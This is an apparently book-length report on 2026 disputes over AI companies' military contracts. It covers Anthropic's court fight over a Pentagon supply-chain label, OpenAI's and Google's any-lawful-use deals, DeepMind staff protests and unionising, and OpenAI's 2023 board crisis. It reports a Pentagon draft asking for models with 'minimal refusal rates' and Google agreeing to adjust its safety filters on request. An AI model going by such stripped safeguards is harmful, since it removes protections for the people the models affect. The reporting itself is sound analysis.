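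OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction does not apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards covered those cases. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board rather than in a distant data centre.

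OpenAI could fairly say that these safeguards went beyond Anthropic's written limits. But surveillance differs from weapons because software can search purchased records in the cloud. On surveillance, the first version of the contract mostly restated existing law and did not mention data bought from brokers, the example Amodei had given two days earlier.

Some OpenAI employees objected to the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

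On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking that relies on "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use the models.

The backlash very probably caused this change, which came within three days and filled the gap that critics had pointed to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that Altman approached Michael about it after the criticism. It is much harder to say whether the employees, the customers or Anthropic's public stand mattered most. The Pentagon conceded little, since by OpenAI's account it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also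 leave room for data on Americans that analysts collect while looking for something else. OpenAI and the Pentagon would not publish the whole contract, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken this one.

A document released later shows that the Pentagon had also wanted changes to the models themselves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract text that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept obtained the text through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI said that it was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours and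 later said that it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The contract of 27 February has the same heading as the released text, but officials blacked out what is beneath it.

We can safely conclude that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to build one. If OpenAI's account is right, the company privately rejected one of the Pentagon's terms and kept the contract. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, also found it worrying that private companies had gained the power to make wartime decisions that should belong to the state, a view close to the Pentagon's.

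### What staff at rival companies added

Employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic in open letters and in court. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities on 13 March and again on 22 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, signed the brief. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who understand the technology best.

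Lin cited the brief by the 38 in her ruling to show that the penalties would discourage other people from speaking out. The government did not dispute this, and trade associations had also argued it, so she would probably have reached the same result without the brief. The appeals court also had the OpenAI and Google employees' brief, along with others from former judges and retired senior officers, and it ruled for the Pentagon.

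The letters and briefs did not stop any of the large suppliers from accepting the clause either. None of these employees withheld work, and their managers could let them defend Anthropic while competing for the contracts it had lost. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation. The protest inside OpenAI about its own contract is more likely to have changed something, because it came with a resignation and a customer boycott.

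### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws against it. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic (2026) challenged separately in the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post. On 27 August she ruled that all three were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The penalties came the day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".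 The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years and had praised the product.

She also found that Anthropic had received no proper notice or chance to respond, and that it did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. Michael had first warned that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, the government instead cited the danger of a tampered update.

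The appeals court was more willing to defer to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June and kept it.

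On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply label on Claude by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two rulings can both stand, because they deal with different measures:

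| Measure | What it barred | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | Anthropic products in contracts for national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
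| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's own systems, including when contractors use it there | The appeals court upheld it in September |

The surviving measure is the one closest to an ordinary buyer's choice. But the judges disagreed about how to assess the risk as well as about scope. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none, while the appeals majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown bad motive.

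### How much the lever moved

Anthropic kept its limits despite the ban, and the company continued to grow. It went public on 19 November, and the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion by the end of that day's trading, the Associated Press reported.

Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lin's injunction had suspended the harshest measures since March. Before the injunction took effect, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. At the third-quarter rate of sales, $3 billion would be between 4% and 5% of a year's revenue, a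 painful but survivable loss. The company might not have survived if Hegseth's post had been applied literally, because it would have lost suppliers as well as customers. The designation under the 2018 law did stay in force throughout, so the company's growth shows that a frontier developer can do without much of the Pentagon's business. But it is little evidence of how one would fare under a boycott that reaches everyone the Pentagon buys from.

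The government had trouble doing without Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around that time, according to news reports cited by Lin. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on paper within a day, but agencies evidently did not regard the two companies' models as interchangeable. Workers rarely have this kind of bargaining power, because it comes from owning a product that the other side still wants.

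There is not enough evidence to count another federal restriction, on one of Anthropic's models, as part of this contest. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June more than 30 people from industry and universities urged the administration to free the model. They cited international competition and the need to patch network vulnerabilities. Neither reason concerns autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans, which suggests, but does not prove, that the dispute is separate.

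The designation may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. Google could defend its own contract to staff by arguing that a refusal carried serious legal and business risks, and Anthropic's treatment made that argument much more believable. After the September ruling, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of greater uncertainty for every contractor. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court and is hardly neutral, but its members are the companies that would have to weigh the risk.

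Anthropic's refusal did not achieve what the company asked for. The Pentagon did not accept the two limits, it kept its any-lawful-use policy, and OpenAI took on classified work the same day. Nor did the military lose Claude immediately, because Amodei promised to keep supplying it "at nominal cost" during the transition. The clearest gain is the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract, which would probably not exist if Anthropic had conceded or kept the argument private. But the publicity hurt Anthropic. If Lin is right about the government's motive, defending the limits in public did the company much more harm than holding them, and it would have lost little more than a contract if it had refused quietly.

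It is too early to say how long any of this will last. Anthropic still had its limits when it went public. Its rehearing request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

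## Google staff and military contracts from 2024 to 2026

In April 2026 Google accepted contract terms allowing any lawful use, which Anthropic had refused two months earlier. Hundreds of Google employees objected, using much the same methods that had ended the company's part in Project Maven in 2018, but this time Google kept its contract. By then its managers had resisted two years of protests over its work for Israel.

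### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, Google and Amazon build data centres in Israel and provide cloud storage to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut the service down or deny it to particular parts of the government. Google has said that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus gives Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers access to advanced AI tools.

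The Nimbus contract's ban on shutting down service makes it much harder for employees to win. Google left Maven by letting an 18-month contract expire, but to satisfy the Nimbus protesters it would have to break a contract with a government.

On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed 28 people the next day for disrupting the workplace. Google later dismissed more people, and No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, put the total at about 50. In 2018 Google's managers had responded to the Maven protest by hosting debates.

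In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, Time magazine reported. The signers made up about 5% of the lab, roughly the share of Google's whole workforce that had signed the Maven letter. Three months later, staff told Time that they had received no meaningful response.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers and found 153 up to March 2025. The number peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have covered fewer protests. Abdalla argues that these actions now succeed less often, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff. Google used both tactics in the Nimbus case.

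### The union drive at DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London have since tried to form a union. A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a binding ballot.

In early May 2026, about a week after news of Google's Pentagon contract, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them. The unions wanted to represent around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, Fortune (2026) reported. In a vote of the CWU's members at DeepMind, 98% backed the request, according to Computer Weekly. Because only union members voted, that figure is a poor guide to opinion across the lab. Google pointed out that there had been no general vote.

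In WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, one employee said a union would probably demand an end to Google's work for the Israeli military, more openness about how customers use its AI, and some assurance about layoffs made possible by automation. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reports that organisers also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would pause work on products such as the Gemini models.

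Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. This opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU described the talks as a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). By November its national officer for technology, John Chadfield, was complaining that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

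The unions applied to the arbitration committee on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith. On 1 December, Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that organisers expected a ballot soon and hoped more than half of the 1,200 eligible staff would vote.

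Organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that would let a military automate killing. Winning the ballot would not be enough to get one, because the compulsory route to recognition covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, and Google argues that the unions may not negotiate about anything else. But a recognised union would give staff a way to organise that managers could not close, unlike the mailing lists they closed after Maven.

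A change in the law has already helped union recruitment. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### The classified contract

When news of a likely Pentagon deal leaked in late April 2026, nearly 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. The deal became public on 27 April. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told the journalist Beatrice Nolan. Google's parent company employed more than 180,000 people at the end of 2024, so the signatories were about 0.5% of the workforce, compared with about 5% in 2018.

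The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, interprets this as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use. OpenAI had defended its own Pentagon contract largely by pointing to the safeguards it controlled. Bullock and another expert judged Google's terms weaker than the published part of OpenAI's.

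Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. According to the DeepMind researcher, management never clearly told them that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it.

When Google revised its AI principles in 2025, it cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. The company told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could also defend its military contracts by pointing to its competitors' similar contracts and to the risks of refusing.

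These are good reasons to work with the Pentagon, but they don't explain why the limits had to be unenforceable. The Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's limits, so it might have rejected the same limits from Google. But in March it had accepted firmer wording on surveillance from OpenAI, which suggests that Google could have got somewhat better terms.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried for two months to prevent the deal. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes in detail how internal persuasion failed, but it gives only his side. He warns readers that they cannot verify his characterisations and should weight them accordingly.

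In January Turner had been looking for a way to stop Google selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he believed it wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he needed perhaps ten of them, or only one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean had publicly criticised immigration enforcement, and in 2018 he had pledged never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

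Turner also had a reason to prefer one person to a group. If several senior employees threaten to leave together, the chief executive can offer some of them large retention bonuses. Once a few accept, the others no longer know who is committed, and each may decide that leaving alone would achieve nothing.

In February, Dean suggested that Turner write to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None replied. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to support the company. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition asking Dean to oppose a similar deal at Google. About 250 people signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic at Turner's request.

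The brief had some effect outside Google. In a New York Times report of 18 March 2026 that Turner reproduces, people familiar with the talks said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract in 2018 after protests. A former official said that the brief had added to these concerns, and Turner takes some of the credit. Despite these concerns, Google and the Pentagon had a deal within six weeks of the report.

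Senior managers kept assuring Turner through March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign a deal allowing any lawful use. He circulated a memo predicting that they would sign one, citing the company's many government contracts and its antitrust troubles. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of them.

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal before a lunch with Dean on 17 March, to give Dean something specific to ask Pichai for. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud and a limit of 10 days on any delay. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea of leading it, and Turner keeps the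 rest of their conversation private.

On 1 April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but said he would not hear back for months. He went back to the two senior staff, asked them to decide either way and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but they didn't reply. Later that month, he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed.

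People in this account reassured Turner or sent him to someone else, but nobody rejected the proposal. They could put him off without consequences because he had no threat of his own to make, and his plan depended on Dean making one.

Turner thinks that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never made that threat. The inference is weak, since Dean may have argued hard in private and lost, or Pichai may have been more worried about the government than about losing Dean. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his proposed terms. So Dean would have had to persuade Google to give up the contract altogether, a much bigger demand than a review board.

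Turner also asked two AI researchers outside the company, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, for public statements. By his account neither issued one, though Russell, speaking at a conference, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket."

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the story, Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". After months of speaking up, he came to favour structural levers: binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

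### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June without another job. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned the same week. When Turner published his account in July, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

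Dean left in August with three other prominent researchers to launch a start-up. He said that Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep them, so Pichai would at least have listened to a threat from Dean in March. Nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. News of it came minutes after Hassabis announced that he was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the lab's troubles to the problems in the title.

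Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, withheld her work before she resigned. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and used AI to route power through electricity grids more efficiently. She told Breese that she felt hypocritical talking about good uses like this without mentioning Nimbus. The day after the Pentagon contract became public, she began what Biddle calls a personal sick-out, combining sick leave with holiday to stop working. Her last day was 20 October. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive effect on society, and that the race to deploy AI agents would "definitely be a net evil".

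One engineer's absence from a project on power grids could hardly slow military work. Her resignation had more effect because she disclosed a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred staff from criticising the company for life. Google said that it did not apply the clause to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Steinhorn reports that by December it was also looking to amend the older contracts. This is the clearest concession that DeepMind staff won in 2026, though it required very little of Google and did not affect any customer.

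Liguori took part in the union drive before she left and still supports it. She argues that AI regulation can't succeed unless the workers who see the technology first have the power to speak. She also thinks AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, though she doesn't think a strike is close.

### Why Google held out this time

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the tech industry, think the balance of power shifted towards employers in 2022. In the Jacobin interview *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan says workers used to have individual bargaining power because they could easily find another job. Employers kept them with perks and freedom, and often lived up to the progressive values staff expected. Then interest rates rose and companies became less willing to spend. Many executives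 had also come to resent their employees' activism, and they targeted diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators for layoffs. Redwine says organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that new efforts are now emerging, mostly over AI.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, also thinks layoffs have weakened staff. The layoffs help explain why so few people across Google signed the 2026 letter, but this explanation fits DeepMind less well. Steinhorn reports that the lab has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries about people leaving. Staff there probably still had a good deal of individual bargaining power, but few of them used it.

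Tan and Redwine also doubt that the usual union strategy can restore workers' power. Organisers using it quietly sign up a majority and save open confrontation for contract negotiations. The strategy assumes that workers know where their leverage is, as factory workers do because production stops when they walk out.

The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology staff, went on strike on the day of the 2024 presidential election. Participation was high, but nothing major broke. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), Tan told Blanc that a large share of tech workers are in research and development, so withholding their labour doesn't hurt current profits. He and Redwine conclude that workers should fight over concrete grievances long before anyone mentions a union, and learn from those fights which teams have leverage.

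Their argument may hold for newspapers but not for frontier AI. A company like Google is spending heavily on unreleased models, so a long research strike could worry its managers even if this year's profits were safe. The advice to start with open conflict is also risky. The Nimbus sit-ins were a fairly close example of that approach, and employees mainly learned from them that Google would fire them.

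Google's closure of its internal forums probably mattered more across the company than inside DeepMind, where Turner could still collect 250 signatures in two days. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff didn't know about the contract, and some didn't know about the letter. Employees also had much less time than in 2018, when they had three months to build pressure before Google decided whether to renew a military contract. In 2026 the leak came only days before the deal became public, and no renewal was due.

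By then OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had AI models even if Google had refused. Other companies had also been ready to take over Maven when Google withdrew in 2018. The bigger difference from 2018 may be that signing no longer made Google stand out, since OpenAI had taken most of the public anger in March and its rivals' contracts attracted less scrutiny.

Fear of retaliation is a stronger explanation. Giving up Maven brought Google some criticism and lost it a small contract. In 2026 the government had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Google had a large government business and antitrust cases to worry about. Turner believes fear of the Trump administration was part of why so many senior people did nothing. Fear can't be the whole explanation, since Google had removed its pledge on weapons a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic,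 but it gave managers who already wanted more military work another reason not to give way.

The money at stake was also larger than for Maven. Google has not published the value of the classified contract, but its 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, the same as Anthropic's. Over two years, that is $100 million a year. If each lost employee cost Google $300,000, as in the Maven calculation, about 330 people a year would have had to leave to offset that amount. At $3 million each, which may be more accurate for some AI researchers, the number would be about 33. News reports name four people who resigned over the contract. For Maven, the break-even number was 30, and a dozen people had already left.

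AI now does some of the engineering, which could make staff easier to replace. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that tech companies are cutting staff as they automate, and that this makes a revolt like the one over Maven harder to organise.

What managers expect of AI may matter as much as what it can already do. Laura Nolan says companies think AI may be able to replace engineers, and a manager who expects to need fewer engineers soon has less reason to make concessions to them now.

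According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace. Organisers told her that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation means researchers are no longer hard to replace.

Automation would probably weaken some people more than others. Those whose work AI cannot do may become more valuable, but if they are few, a company can afford large bonuses to keep them.

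### The five questions

The union drive is still under way. The answers for the other three disputes are:

| Question | Project Nimbus | Pentagon contract | Lifetime ban on criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did staff demand? | An end to the contract | No classified AI work; Turner sought binding limits | Freedom to criticise the company |
| What changed? | Google kept the contract and dismissed protesters | Google signed; some Pentagon officials had hesitated | Google changed new contracts and is looking to amend old ones |
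| Would it have changed anyway? | No concession to explain | Some of the hesitation dated from Maven | Probably not so soon |
| Did the work move elsewhere? | No | No | Does not apply |
| How long did the change last? | No concession to measure | The hesitation lasted weeks | Too early to say |

Google might have accepted even weaker terms without the protests. Turner accepts that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, though he thinks the terms were close to the worst he could imagine. Google apparently dropped a bid for a drone contract because of an ethics review, so it still turns down some weapons work. Such reviews are easier when a contract's purpose is obvious in advance. Under an any-lawful-use contract, Google may never find out what the Pentagon does with Gemini, and its employees will have fewer specific projects to refuse.

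## Leaving as a group at OpenAI in 2020 and 2023

Alex Turner decided against organising a joint threat to resign at Google because he expected management to buy off part of the group. At OpenAI, groups have stayed together twice. In late 2020, several senior people left and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Unlike Google's protesters, both groups found outsiders willing to supply money and compute.

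### How Anthropic began

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft agreed to put in $1 billion. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of journalist Karen Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, some people in Dario Amodei's group thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had led them to expect.

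Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research. When the company announced his departure in December 2020, Altman said Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic the next month. The founders included his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped show that language models improve predictably with more compute, were also founders.

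Amodei has denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He has also said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that models needed safety research as well as scale. His account is compatible with Hao's, since people can accept a deal and still lose trust in the person who described it to them.

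The founders wanted to keep building frontier models, which required a lot of money. They raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. In April 2022 they raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Google then invested about $300 million, and in September 2023 Amazon promised up to $4 billion. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were both interested in AI risk, while Google and Amazon had commercial reasons to back a rival to OpenAI, since they sell computing power and were competing with Microsoft.

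### Higher standards or a faster race

Anthropic's leaders describe their strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company with stricter safety practices competes at the frontier and its rivals feel pressure to match those practices. The spread of published safety policies fits this description. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy setting out the safeguards that specific dangerous capabilities would require. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. By 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published one.

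Anthropic's policy came first, but that doesn't prove it caused the others. METR's founders had also been developing the idea, and the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Without Anthropic, some policies would still have appeared, though probably later or in weaker form. A policy also matters only as far as it changes what a company does. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its two limits for the Pentagon is better evidence that a separate company made a difference, because OpenAI signed an agreement.

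On the other reading, the departures created a second company racing to build the same technology. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that managers then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If this report is right, holding Claude back did not prevent the acceleration Anthropic wanted to avoid. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

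OpenAI had other reasons to hurry. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and found that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. Microsoft had invested in 2019 partly because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. The race was under way before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI would very likely have released a chatbot within a year or so even if Anthropic had never been founded.

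The evidence that Anthropic hastened one important release is more direct than the evidence that it raised its rivals' standards. But that release may have come only a few months early, and a safety policy could matter most for models that nobody has built yet. The departures didn't stop OpenAI from building GPT-4. They also didn't take skilled people out of frontier AI, because the people who left went on doing similar work with new funding.

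### From Altman's dismissal to his return

By 2023 Altman's critics included members of OpenAI's board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, collected evidence about Altman after talking with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony in Musk's case. All four voted to dismiss Altman. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

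Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired. Microsoft had learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chairman. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

On Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready to file on Monday morning for a new subsidiary that Altman and his colleagues could join. Over the weekend, OpenAI's directors discussed bringing Altman back but could not agree on terms with him.

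On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. The directors said they stood by their decision to fire Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them.

The staff letter came on Monday 20 November. Its signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, according to excerpts in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, leaving three directors holding out. Reported totals differ because people kept signing. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, counted more than 700 of 770 employees, while The Irish Times'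 *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747, or 97% of staff, by the end of the day.

On Tuesday Altman texted with Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible new directors. Nadella later testified that he opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors, GeekWire reported. Greene had run Google Cloud during the Maven protest. Nadella pointed out that OpenAI's board could have ignored his views, and the outgoing directors did formally appoint their successors. Late that night, already 22 November on the US East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

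### Why the board dismissed him

OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The company gave no examples. Sutskever went further in his report, writing of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

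Some examples have since come out. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the company's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

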